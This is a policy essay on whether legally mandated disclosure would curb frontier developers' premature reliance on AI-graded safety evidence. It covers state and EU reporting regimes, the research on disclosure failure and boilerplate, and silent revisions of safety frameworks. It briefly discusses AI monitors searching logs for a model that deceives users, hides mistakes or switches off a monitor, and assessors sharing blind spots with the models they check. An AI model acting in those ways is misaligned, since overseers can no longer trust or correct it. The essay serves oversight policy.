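# Would mandated disclosure check premature reliance on AI safety judgment?

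## What would be disclosed, to whom, and what it is meant to prevent

Mandated disclosure legally requires people or companies to give others specified information, but does not otherwise restrict what they do. A manufacturer may sell a sugary cereal as long as the label lists the sugar, and a company may lose money as long as its accounts show the loss. Since 2025, legislators in the United States and regulators in Europe have required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish or file documents about how they assess the most serious risks from their models.

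AI systems now do part of the work of safety assessment. A developer may act on their conclusions before anyone knows how accurate they are. One proposed check is to legally require developers to disclose that they have done this.

### How AI systems produce safety evidence

AI-produced safety evidence means test results, gradings, searches, reviews or conclusions about a model's safety that an AI system generated. An AI system can run a test by playing a persistent user who tries, over a long conversation, to talk a new model into helping with a biological weapon. It can grade ten thousand answers to hazardous chemistry questions, marking each one as a refusal or as useful help. It can search transcripts, such as the logs of a new model's work on the company's own software, for signs that the new model hid a mistake or switched off a monitor. It can also review the draft of a system card,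 the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities and safety tests, and list the claims that the results do not support.

AI graders are useful because modern tests produce far more text than a safety team can read, and the graders do not get tired. But as a release date approaches, schedule pressure discourages teams from checking them. A clean result from the grader removes a reason to wait, while checking the grader takes days of skilled work and can delay the release but not speed it up. Staff are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without adequate checking. A team in a hurry can therefore come to treat the grader's results as settled without deciding to.

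### Reliance and premature reliance

Reliance here means giving weight to AI-produced safety evidence in a decision to train, internally use or release a model. This is not wrong in itself. Premature reliance means giving the evidence more weight than current knowledge of its accuracy justifies.

Suppose a developer has 40,000 transcripts of a new model at work. An AI system searches them for attempts to deceive users and flags 60. Staff read the 60, judge them harmless, and the company releases the model. However carefully they read those 60, nobody knows how many deceptive transcripts the search missed among the other 39,940. If staff had also read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no deception, they could have concluded with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts were deceptive, assuming that people recognise deception when they read it.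 Nearly 400 could still be deceptive, which might be acceptable for a limited trial but not for a general release. The company would at least have some idea how reliable its search was.

The test is what the developer knew when it decided, not how things turned out. The release in the example would have rested on premature reliance even if the model is perfectly honest. A developer that had measured its search tool thoroughly would have relied on it reasonably, even if the tool later had a rare miss.

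### The example duty

Proposals to disclose this kind of reliance could take many forms, so it helps to fix one. Under the example duty, a frontier developer that decides to train, use internally or release a model has to state:

1. which safety conclusions rested on AI-produced evidence;
2. which model produced the evidence, and how that model is related to the one assessed;
3. how much of the evidence humans checked, and with what result;
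4. what the decision would have been without it.

A candid entry for the transcript search might read: "The conclusion that the model does not deceive users rested on an AI search by the model's immediate predecessor. Staff read 60 of the 40,000 transcripts, all of them flagged, and found no serious case. Without the search, the company would have postponed the release by three weeks to read a larger sample."

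The relation between the two models matters because models with a common ancestry may share blind spots, so the assessor may overlook faults it has itself. The figure for human checking shows how much anyone knows about the assessor's accuracy, and a practised reader would notice that in this entry nobody opened an unflagged transcript. The statement about the alternative decision shows whether the evidence changed the company's decision or only supported a conclusion it had already reached. That statement is the hardest part to verify, since it describes something that did not happen.

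The example duty forbids nothing. A developer that checked none of its AI gradings complies by saying so.

### What four existing regimes require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

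A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits such risks. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report, or a system card with the same contents. The report summarises the catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took under its framework.

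Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a public report. Instead, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. According to Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers submit these summaries confidentially. The act also exempts them from public records requests.

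New York and Illinois copied most of this, often word for word. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act gives the state slightly more control over timing, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The Illinois law, SB 315, followed on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's requirement for a yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two states.

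In the European Union, the AI Act sets legal duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the act. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories must send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office before placing a model on the market. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that signatories must track, document and report serious incidents throughout the model's life.

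| Regime | Report at release | Reports on internal use | Incident deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public transparency report | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Public transparency report | Confidential summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
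| Illinois SB 315 | Public transparency report, with machine-readable summaries | Confidential summaries to the state's emergency management agency, normally every three months | 72 hours | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report to the AI Office | No separate periodic summary; the Model Report covers the model's risks | Varies with severity | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

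All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the staggered Illinois start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later date for the transparency report, but that report must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that developers do not need to have until 2028. In its first year, the Illinois report may therefore contain little about risk assessments, which are the part relevant to AI-produced evidence.

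None of the state laws requires a report when a developer decides to train a model. They require public reports at release, and the confidential summaries may arrive months after internal use has begun. The example duty covers the decisions to train a model, use it internally and release it, so it would apply earlier than the state laws do.

### Whether any of them covers AI-produced evidence

Under the reporting sections of the three state laws, a developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but need not say whether a person or a model graded the tests. The developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, and how it handles the risk of a model circumventing oversight. A developer could discuss its AI graders under either heading. It could also leave them out, as long as what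 it does publish is not materially misleading.

The European Code comes closer. Its Model Report must explain how the developer conducted and scored its evaluations, which covers AI graders but doesn't mention them specifically. A company could answer in one sentence ("a language model scored the responses") and give no figure for human checking. The example duty would therefore add to all four regimes, though less to the European one.

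A state is free to enact the example duty for now, because federal law has not displaced state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, lists the main attempts to displace them in the past year as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, might displace some of them. One section would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and a state version of the example duty looks like such an obligation. In November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for a softer rule that would let more protective state laws survive. The bill would also create independent, licensed verifiers who,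 according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would have access to a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. They could find out who or what graded the tests even if no form required the company to say.

### Who might read a disclosure

Different readers can act on the same entry in different ways. Members of the public can stop using a product or press politicians to act. Customers, especially large companies, can switch suppliers, ask for contractual assurances, or keep the model away from sensitive work. Investors can question management and reprice the risk.

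Regulators can ask follow-up questions and compare one developer with another, but the three state laws do not let an agency halt a release because of what a transparency report contains. Independent evaluators can rerun a test, or point out that a 60-transcript check proves little. Employees know whether the published account matches what happened. California and Illinois protect staff who report dangers or violations, while CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, finds no such protection in the RAISE Act. Courts can compel documents that no one else has seen, though usually only after some harm.

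Much depends on who sees the entry. If the example duty followed the pattern for internal use, a state agency would receive the entry in a confidential summary, and customers, investors and outside evaluators would never see it.

### Two views of what the duty is for

On one view, disclosure mainly serves accountability after the fact. Outsiders cannot judge an AI grader's accuracy in the days around a release, and the law would give them no veto even if they could. But a dated statement records what the developer knew and what it chose not to check. If the model later causes harm, the company cannot easily claim that its staff had reviewed everything, or that nobody realised how much they had relied on the search tool. The California legislature partly takes this view in its findings. It says that transparency can advance accountability, and adds that collective safety "will depend in part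 on frontier developers taking due care", which suggests that reporting does not itself supply that care. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, likewise presents the act as a way to generate evidence for future policy and to let government verify what companies claim.

The other view is that disclosure shapes the decision itself. To report how many gradings humans checked, the company must first count them, and a manager who sees that the figure is zero may have a sample checked before signing. On this view, the duty can work even if no outsider reads the disclosure. The think tank IAPS argues along these lines in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. It proposes that whenever a developer puts a substantially more capable or riskier model to internal use, it should write a risk report and argue why the model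 is safe to deploy, so that it manages the risks before they materialise.

Each view has an obvious weakness. A good record can support an investigation after a catastrophe, but the investigation may come too late to help anyone. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) asks policymakers whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk at all. Disclosure can influence the decision only if the developer writes the entry before making up its mind, and a company can just as well decide first and complete the form later. The history of SB 53 also gives some reason for caution, because disclosure was what remained after a requirement to act had failed. CSIS recounts that legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator in July 2025 and then removed it, leaving developers to disclose whether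 they had used one.

The same disclosure duty can support accountability and change decisions, and the first may lead to the second, because a manager who expects an investigator to read the entry one day has a reason to order the sample now. But the two claims need different evidence. Testing whether disclosure supports accountability means checking whether the entries are specific and true, whether they are preserved (SB 53 and its two successors require developers to keep unredacted versions of redacted documents for five years), and whether anyone with power over the developer has obtained such records and used them. To show that disclosure changes decisions, researchers would have to compare developers under the duty with the same companies before the rule, or with similar companies outside it, and find that the duty made them check more, wait longer or rely less on AI judgment. Accurate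 reports would establish the first claim but not the second, because a developer can describe its premature reliance precisely and go ahead anyway.

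## Who reads safety disclosures and what they can do with them

### The case against mandated disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), by the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider, is the most sweeping attack on mandated disclosure. They searched the laws of three states, found several hundred disclosure statutes, reviewed the research on whether such rules work, and concluded that the rules chronically fail. They criticize rules that require a specialist, such as a lender or a surgeon, to give standard information to someone facing an unfamiliar decision. Such a rule works only if the lawmaker, the discloser and the reader each do a difficult job well.

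Mandated disclosure starts to go wrong with lawmakers, who choose it even for problems that need something else. It is politically easy because companies would rather disclose than face stricter rules. The list of required items then grows, because lawmakers find another to add after each scandal and almost nobody campaigns to remove one. The requirements are also hard to word, since disclosers have to guess what a vague standard covers, and lawmakers can write a precise one only if they know in advance which facts will matter.

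The discloser then has to work out what the rule means, collect the information and present it. Even an honest discloser can find this hard. Ben-Shahar and Schneider imagine a doctor who must tell patients what a reasonable person would want to know about aspirin, which has more than twenty possible side effects, from heartburn to hepatitis. They add that ethics committees, which have no product to sell, disagree enormously about what to tell volunteers in the same medical study.

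The example duty would raise the same difficulty. If an AI system grades nearly all of a developer's tests, nearly all of the developer's safety conclusions rest partly on AI-produced evidence, and a cautious lawyer would list every one. Readers would then have to search that list for the two or three conclusions that the release depended on.

The last step in disclosure falls to readers, who have to find the information, understand it and use it to choose. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a survey in which fewer than 1% of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. In another study, where most participants had some college education, 40% could not solve a basic probability problem or convert a percentage to a proportion. Spotting the gap in the candid entry about the transcript search takes more skill than either of those tasks.

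A disclosure that has to pass many steps can easily fail at one of them. If there are five independent steps and each succeeds four times in five, all five succeed only about one time in three.

### Overload and accumulation

Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish overload from accumulation. Overload occurs when a single document contains more than the reader can use. For example, the warnings that American police read to suspects average 96 words, while one researcher put the most that people can process at under 75. Accumulation occurs across documents, which may each be short and clear but together take more time than the reader has.

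Better drafting can reduce the overload from a single disclosure, but it does little about the accumulation of disclosures. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) describes how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned its mortgage form, which then did well in laboratory tests. But a borrower signing a real mortgage receives at least 50 forms, and the Bureau's is one of them. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture. Every lawmaker who adds a form uses up a little of people's attention without considering how that affects the other forms, and no single agency has the authority to reduce the number of forms.

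### How few people read

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Opening the licence took almost no effort, so the researchers concluded that the effort of reading and understanding it deterred shoppers.

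Bakos and colleagues were testing an argument that economists use against regulation, which holds that not everyone needs to read the terms. If enough buyers do, and sellers cannot tell them from the rest, sellers must offer everyone decent terms or lose the readers' business. In the 2009 version of the study, they estimated what it would cost a seller to offer just one term in the buyer's favour, maintenance and support. Offering it would have cost more than losing every informed buyer, and probably still would have if there had been ten times as many of them. They did not conclude that the licences were unfair, since concern for reputation may restrain sellers even when nobody reads the terms.

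Putting disclosures in front of people is not enough either. Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that displaying the licence more prominently hardly raised readership. Shoppers who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

Some customers of AI developers are better placed than software shoppers to use disclosures, because they spend a great deal and employ lawyers. But a developer knows who these customers are, which breaks the condition that sellers cannot tell readers from non-readers. It can give a bank a contractual promise and change nothing for everyone else. In addition, a bad warranty hurts the buyer who didn't read it, whereas a model that helps someone attack a power grid mostly hurts people who never bought it. A customer could therefore understand the disclosure and still have little reason to leave.

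### Expert readers

Professionals read and understand more. Paredes (2003), in *Blinded by the Light*, examined whether that is enough for American securities law, which relies on analysts, fund managers and brokers to digest company filings. In experiments on information overload, people's decisions improve with more information up to a point, then get worse. Paredes argues that the same happens to experts, though they can handle more information before their decisions worsen and the decline is slower, and cites research in which auditors became overloaded.

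Two findings Paredes collects matter for anyone reviewing a safety case. More information often makes people more confident even as their decisions get worse. People who expect to justify their judgments to others also try to use all the information they have, which can lead them to give weight to barely relevant details.

Paredes wanted more research before regulators cut disclosure significantly. After a term as a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Paredes was still more optimistic than Ben-Shahar and Schneider. But in The Regulatory Review's *Information Overload and Mandatory Securities Regulation Disclosure* (2015), Paredes complained that company filings were too long and repetitive. One suggestion was to layer them, with a short summary on top that links to the detail.

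### What counts as failure

Several critics accept much of this evidence but reject the conclusion. Eric Orts, writing in The Regulatory Review, points to Energy Star labels, fuel economy estimates and greenhouse gas reporting as apparent successes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book leaves out. He also objects to one of the book's illustrations, the enormous scroll of iTunes terms, because Apple's lawyers wrote much of that text to protect Apple and no government required it. The software study is limited for the same reason. It is good evidence that shoppers ignore long legal documents, but a software licence is a private contract, not a disclosure that a regulator designed for shoppers.

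Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with roughly 85% of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case but points out that they never say what would count as success. Without a stated standard, any disclosure can be judged a success or a failure. He distinguishes the static aim of helping buyers choose among products already on sale from the dynamic aim of giving sellers a reason to improve those products. Low readership counts heavily against the static aim but less against the dynamic one. For example, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026), mutual fund disclosures protect investors by changing how the funds operate, whether or not investors read them.

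In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied eight American disclosure systems. They found that disclosures that depend on readers generally work only when the information becomes part of the routine decisions of both readers and disclosers. Readers must get the information when and where they decide, in a form they can use, and the benefit must outweigh the effort of using it. Disclosers must then notice how readers react and take that into account.

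Restaurants in Los Angeles County have to display a hygiene grade in the window, where diners can see it before they go in. Business moved towards restaurants with high grades, and hygiene improved. State schemes to disclose medical errors did much worse. It often took an expert investigation to distinguish an error from an unavoidable bad outcome, and patients went on choosing hospitals on the advice of doctors, friends and family. The duty to disclose was also hard to enforce, because few people were present when a mistake happened.

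AI-produced safety evidence looks more like the medical errors. Finding out whether a grader missed something takes expert work, and usually only the developer's staff can do it. An ordinary user choosing a chatbot would not naturally come across the share of gradings that humans checked. The Los Angeles grade also comes from a government inspector, while under the example duty the developer would report on itself. Expert readers are more likely to use the disclosures, because an evaluator who examines every major release could add the four fields to an existing routine.

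### Whether intermediaries make a mandate unnecessary

An intermediary is an expert reader, such as an evaluator, journalist or analyst, who digests disclosures for others. Ben-Shahar argues that intermediaries weaken the case for a mandate. When intermediaries are reliable, people can follow their advice instead of reading disclosures, and the intermediaries do not need a mandate to do their work. This argument is plausible for toasters, because a reviewer can buy one, test it and publish a verdict without the maker's help.

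An evaluator can find out some things about a released AI model by paying for access and running tests. But nobody outside the company can buy the logs of the model's internal work, the error rate of the company's grader or the number of grades that staff checked. Fung and colleagues observe that journalists and consumer groups try to uncover hidden information, but private parties cannot compel disclosure.

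A developer can voluntarily let outside evaluators test its models. Anthropic let several outside groups, some in government, test its Claude Mythos Preview model, and the model's *System Card* (2026) reports some of their results. Under such arrangements, though, the company decides whom to invite and what to show them.

Another argument is that companies will publish what matters without a law, because investors assume the worst of a company that keeps quiet. Paredes notes the standard reply that managers with bad news may hold it back and hope things improve. The argument for voluntary disclosure is especially weak for AI graders, because investors can hold silence against a developer only if they know there was something to report, and they may not know that a grader was involved.

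Intermediaries therefore need the mandate for this kind of evidence. They also make the chain argument less damaging, because one competent reader of a safety disclosure can warn everyone, whereas every borrower has to understand their own mortgage. Suppose that five expert groups read the entry about the transcript search, and each has a 30% chance of noticing that nobody opened an unflagged transcript. If they read independently, the chance that at least one notices is 83%. The chance is lower if they copy one another or all use the same AI model to summarise the document.

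### What one developer published in 2026

Expert readers have a lot to get through. Going by their contents lists, the Mythos Preview card, published on 7 April, has at least 245 pages, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, has at least 246. That is at least 491 pages in just over seven weeks, not counting the Claude Opus 4.7 card, which came out between the two. A risk report followed in August. For comparison, Paredes quotes a research director at the investment research firm Morningstar, who told the SEC in 2002 that a 220-page annual report from the telecoms company Nortel should be shorter.

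The documents also depend on one another, so readers face accumulation as well as overload. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic concludes that the model does not raise the risk from misalignment above the level given in the earlier risk update for Mythos Preview. A reader has to read that update too in order to judge the conclusion. Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons since the previous card, so anyone comparing the two cards has to compare the definitions first.

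Some people read these disclosures closely. One day after the Mythos Preview card appeared, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, and removed a quotation that came from a different model. Six days after the Opus 4.8 card appeared, the company corrected a phrase about a token limit more than 200 pages into the document. The changelogs do not record whether staff or outsiders found the mistakes. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviews developers' risk reports. There seems to be no count of system card readers comparable to the one in the software study, but a small readership would matter less for system cards than it does for mortgage disclosures.

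### Where the four fields would sit

Neither card has the information covered by the example duty in one place. In the Mythos Preview card, headings with the word "automated" appear in the chapters on biological risk, alignment and the model's own welfare. A reader has to open each section to find out whether an AI system made the judgment, because "automated" can also describe a simple script that marks a multiple-choice test.

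| Field of the example duty | Where to look in the Mythos Preview card | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions that rested on AI-produced evidence | Biological risk tests from page 29, monitoring of pilot use on page 64, behavioural audit from page 71 | Evaluators, who could choose which tests to repeat |
| The model that produced the evidence | The description of method in each of those sections | Evaluators, who could repeat the test with an unrelated model |
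| How much humans checked | The same sections | Regulators, who could compare developers, and large customers, who could ask for a minimum |
| The decision without the evidence | The release decision process, from page 13 | Courts and investigators, who could compare it with internal records |

The fourth field is the least useful to outsiders at the time of disclosure, because only people with access to internal records can test it. The third is the easiest to use, because it is a number. All four would fit on one page at the front, with references to the detailed sections, much as Paredes proposed for company filings.

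Readers can now also ask an AI system to find the four answers in a 250-page document, so length is less of an obstacle than it was in 2003. But the system cannot supply an answer that the developer left out. A regulator who leaves the whole judgment to the system is also relying on AI to assess safety, so they too need to know how often it is wrong.

Timing limits these readers too. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February, and staff had been using it for six weeks when the company published the card describing how it had assessed the model. Nobody outside the company could have used the card to question the decision to start internal use.

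### What regulators can read

Little is publicly known about how much of this material regulators can absorb, but the historical record is discouraging. American officials have long collected vast amounts of information from companies, and Fung and colleagues write that most of it made a "one-way trip" to Washington or a state capital and stayed scattered in government files. Paredes mentions officials only briefly, in a footnote which says that government experts judging investments would have the same biases as everyone else, but gives no evidence on how much they can read.

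If eight large developers each sent a confidential summary every three months, California's Office of Emergency Services would receive 32 a year, which one official could read. The office is more likely to lack expertise than time. It needs someone who understands why a check of 60 flagged transcripts proves so little, and an emergency agency has not usually had a reason to hire such a person. New York is setting up a dedicated office, which may find it easier to recruit specialists. From 2027, agencies in three states will receive similar summaries from the same companies, so each will need this expertise unless they share the work. Because the summaries are confidential, outside experts cannot point out what an official has missed.

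Fixed fields in disclosures would make up for some of the expertise that readers lack. Fung and colleagues note that only government can require every company to report the same measures in the same format at the same time. An official comparing eight such figures could see which developer had checked none of its AI gradings, even without knowing how an AI grader works.

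## Standard wording and what a disclosure actually reveals

Fixed fields help an official compare developers only if the developers write something specific in them. In a field for how much of the evidence humans checked, one developer might write "312 of 10,000 gradings" and another might write "our experts review AI outputs as appropriate". The second answer is boilerplate, meaning standard wording that fits almost any situation and so reveals little about this one.

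### Why disclosers drift towards boilerplate

Vague text is easy to write. Anyone can say that experts review outputs, but to give a number such as 312, somebody has to keep a log and count. Vague text is also hard to prove false. If staff looked at a single grading, then experts did review outputs, and "as appropriate" lets the company decide how many reviews were enough. It is also safe to copy. A sentence that a regulator accepted last year will probably pass again, while a new one needs review by the lawyers, who have their own reasons to prefer the old one.

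This doesn't require bad faith. A developer that tested its AI grader for weeks saves effort by using the standard sentence, and so does one that never tested its grader. When both use it, a reader can't tell which developer did the testing.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI in their annual reports, treats a statement as boilerplate if it would fit any other company that mentions AI equally well. "AI poses risks to our business that we continue to monitor" is boilerplate by this test. The study's middle grade is for statements that name a particular risk but give no concrete response to it. The one-sentence answer that the European Code seems to allow ("a language model scored the responses") is about as informative as a middle-grade statement, because it names the method but doesn't say how well it worked.

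### What company filings show

The 10-K, the annual report that American public companies file with the SEC, is the best long record of disclosure wording. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 of these reports from 10,452 companies, covering 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The researchers counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year. The amount of boilerplate and the amount of text that companies repeated from their own previous report both tripled. The reports also contained fewer specific names, dates and figures for their length.

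To find out why, Dyer and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts text into topics by which words occur together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all the growth: the fair value of assets, internal controls and risk factors. American regulators had imposed new disclosure rules on all three in the mid-2000s, and the text on each topic jumped when its rule took effect. The researchers also looked at 16,038 annual reports from foreign companies, which did not have to follow the rules on internal controls and risk factors. Those reports had almost no text on either topic, before or after the rules took effect. This is good evidence that the mandates produced the extra text, though the foreign companies may differ in other ways.

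When the SEC made a risk-factor section compulsory in 2005, the riskiest companies added relatively little, because many already described their risks voluntarily. The least risky companies added much more, and more of what they wrote was boilerplate. Companies that reported a loss also tended to write vaguer and less readable reports, perhaps to obscure the bad news. Readers therefore can't infer much from vague text, since it may come from a company with nothing to report or from one with something to hide.

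Disclosures about internal controls are the closest parallel to disclosures about AI safety checks, because in both a company describes how it checks itself. In the median report, 86.9% of the text on internal controls was boilerplate, compared with 29.4% of the text on risk factors. One typical paragraph includes the warning that a control system "can provide only reasonable, not absolute, assurance", which is true of every control system. Dyer and colleagues were not surprised by the high figure, because the rules prescribe fairly closely what companies must disclose about internal controls.

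This is a warning for the example duty, since fixed fields might also lead developers to write standard sentences. But the measure would count a sentence as boilerplate if every developer wrote "The number of gradings that staff checked was" and then filled in its own figure, even though readers need that figure. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the wording, not its usefulness.

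Direct evidence on usefulness is more encouraging. In filings from 2005 to 2009, the first years of the compulsory section, companies facing more risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. Measures of each company's risk and its market value also reflected what the section contained. So investors can learn something from mandated disclosures even when they contain a lot of padding. But researchers could compare the text with an outside measure of risk based on share prices, and there is nothing comparable for the safety of an AI model.

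Changes to a company's standard wording can be revealing. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) used the complete history of American companies' quarterly and annual filings to study what followed when a company altered its text. An investor who bought shares in the companies that left their wording alone and bet against those that changed it would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, beyond what the usual measures of risk explain. Changes also predicted later profits, news and bankruptcies. Yet share prices did not react when the filings came out, which suggests that investors hadn't noticed the changes, though they could have found them by comparing the new public filings with the old ones.

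Companies now write about AI in the same filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) tracks AI keywords through five years of 10-Ks, focusing on the risk factors section, where a mention suggests that the company considers the risk significant. A keyword count shows how common such mentions are, but it counts "we continue to monitor" the same as a detailed account of a failed test, so someone still has to assess the substance.

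### Deciding that the duty does not apply

A company may not need vague wording if it can decide that it has nothing to disclose. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen or rank job applicants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and notify candidates.

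For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found 18 posted audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether their software falls within the law's scope, and one that decides it doesn't can lawfully post nothing. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing broke the law.

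The city had more power to investigate than the students did, but it seems to have learned little more. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state comptroller's office examined how the city's consumer department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors, whose findings came out in December 2025, reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. A violation can cost an employer $500 to $1,500 a day only if the city detects it.

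The example duty avoids part of this problem by requiring an entry for every decision it covers. A developer that thinks no safety conclusion rested on AI-produced evidence has to write "none". An employee or a court can compare that answer with the company's records, which they couldn't do if the developer had left the entry blank.

The words "rested on" still leave developers some discretion. A developer could call an AI search "supplementary" and leave it out of the disclosure, even if the company would not have released the model without it. Lawmakers could close most of this gap by linking the first field to the fourth, so that a decision counts as resting on a piece of evidence if the decision would have been different without it.

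### What went wrong with data disclosure

California's AB 2013 already requires developers of generative AI systems to post high-level summaries of the datasets used to train them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies in rules of this kind.

They call the first one the specification gap, meaning that the law asks for information that doesn't serve its purpose. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book needs some way to search the training data. AB 2013 requires the developer to state whether its datasets include any copyrighted material, but a truthful "yes" doesn't tell her whether they include her book.

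The example duty has a similar gap. Its third field records how much of the evidence humans checked, but the purpose is to find out how often the AI system was wrong. In the transcript search, staff read only flagged transcripts, so "60" would be a correct answer but would give no information about what the search missed. The field would work better if it also recorded how staff chose what to check.

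Another problem is enforcement, because nobody verifies what companies report. Shen and colleagues use food labels as their example because advocates of AI disclosure often cite those labels as a model. When American regulators tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two agencies responsible later stopped random sampling. AI disclosures may be even harder to verify, since outsiders usually can't reconstruct a training dataset from the finished model.

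The last of the three is the impact gap. A developer can comply in full and change nothing, for example by listing thousands of data sources in no useful order or by describing them all as "publicly available online content". Companies can also report too much. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. Someone with a sesame allergy then has fewer foods to choose from and may be no safer. A developer could similarly protect itself by declaring AI involvement in every conclusion.

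### How developers word and revise their safety frameworks

Developers' published safety frameworks are full of flexible wording. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

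Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development. They often set their limits on acceptable risk using words like "severe", which they didn't define in measurable terms. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has kept a promise to consider something.

The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and a company may do more than its framework commits it to. Developers can also reasonably want some flexibility when the science is unsettled. But unsettled science doesn't explain all of the low scores, since a company that matched the best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

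Frameworks also change, often without clear notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Developers published some account of the changes for eight of the revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published none. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

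The eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30% of them and, for another 34%, mentioned the commitment or the general area without explaining what had changed. Zhu combines the two groups into a "silent revision rate" of 64%.

Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the stricter count, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For instance, one Google DeepMind threshold, for AI that speeds up research and development, originally gave a doubling of the pace as an example. The later version dropped the number, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu does not accuse anyone of concealment, and suggests that the people who write these accounts may simply be keen on the new parts.

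Longer explanations did not help much. Accounts that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer changes silent, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most reliable format was a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu traced one Anthropic revision that came with a redline and found five material changes, two of which were missing from the accompanying prose summaries. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, and 58 of that revision's 86 changes were silent by the stricter count.

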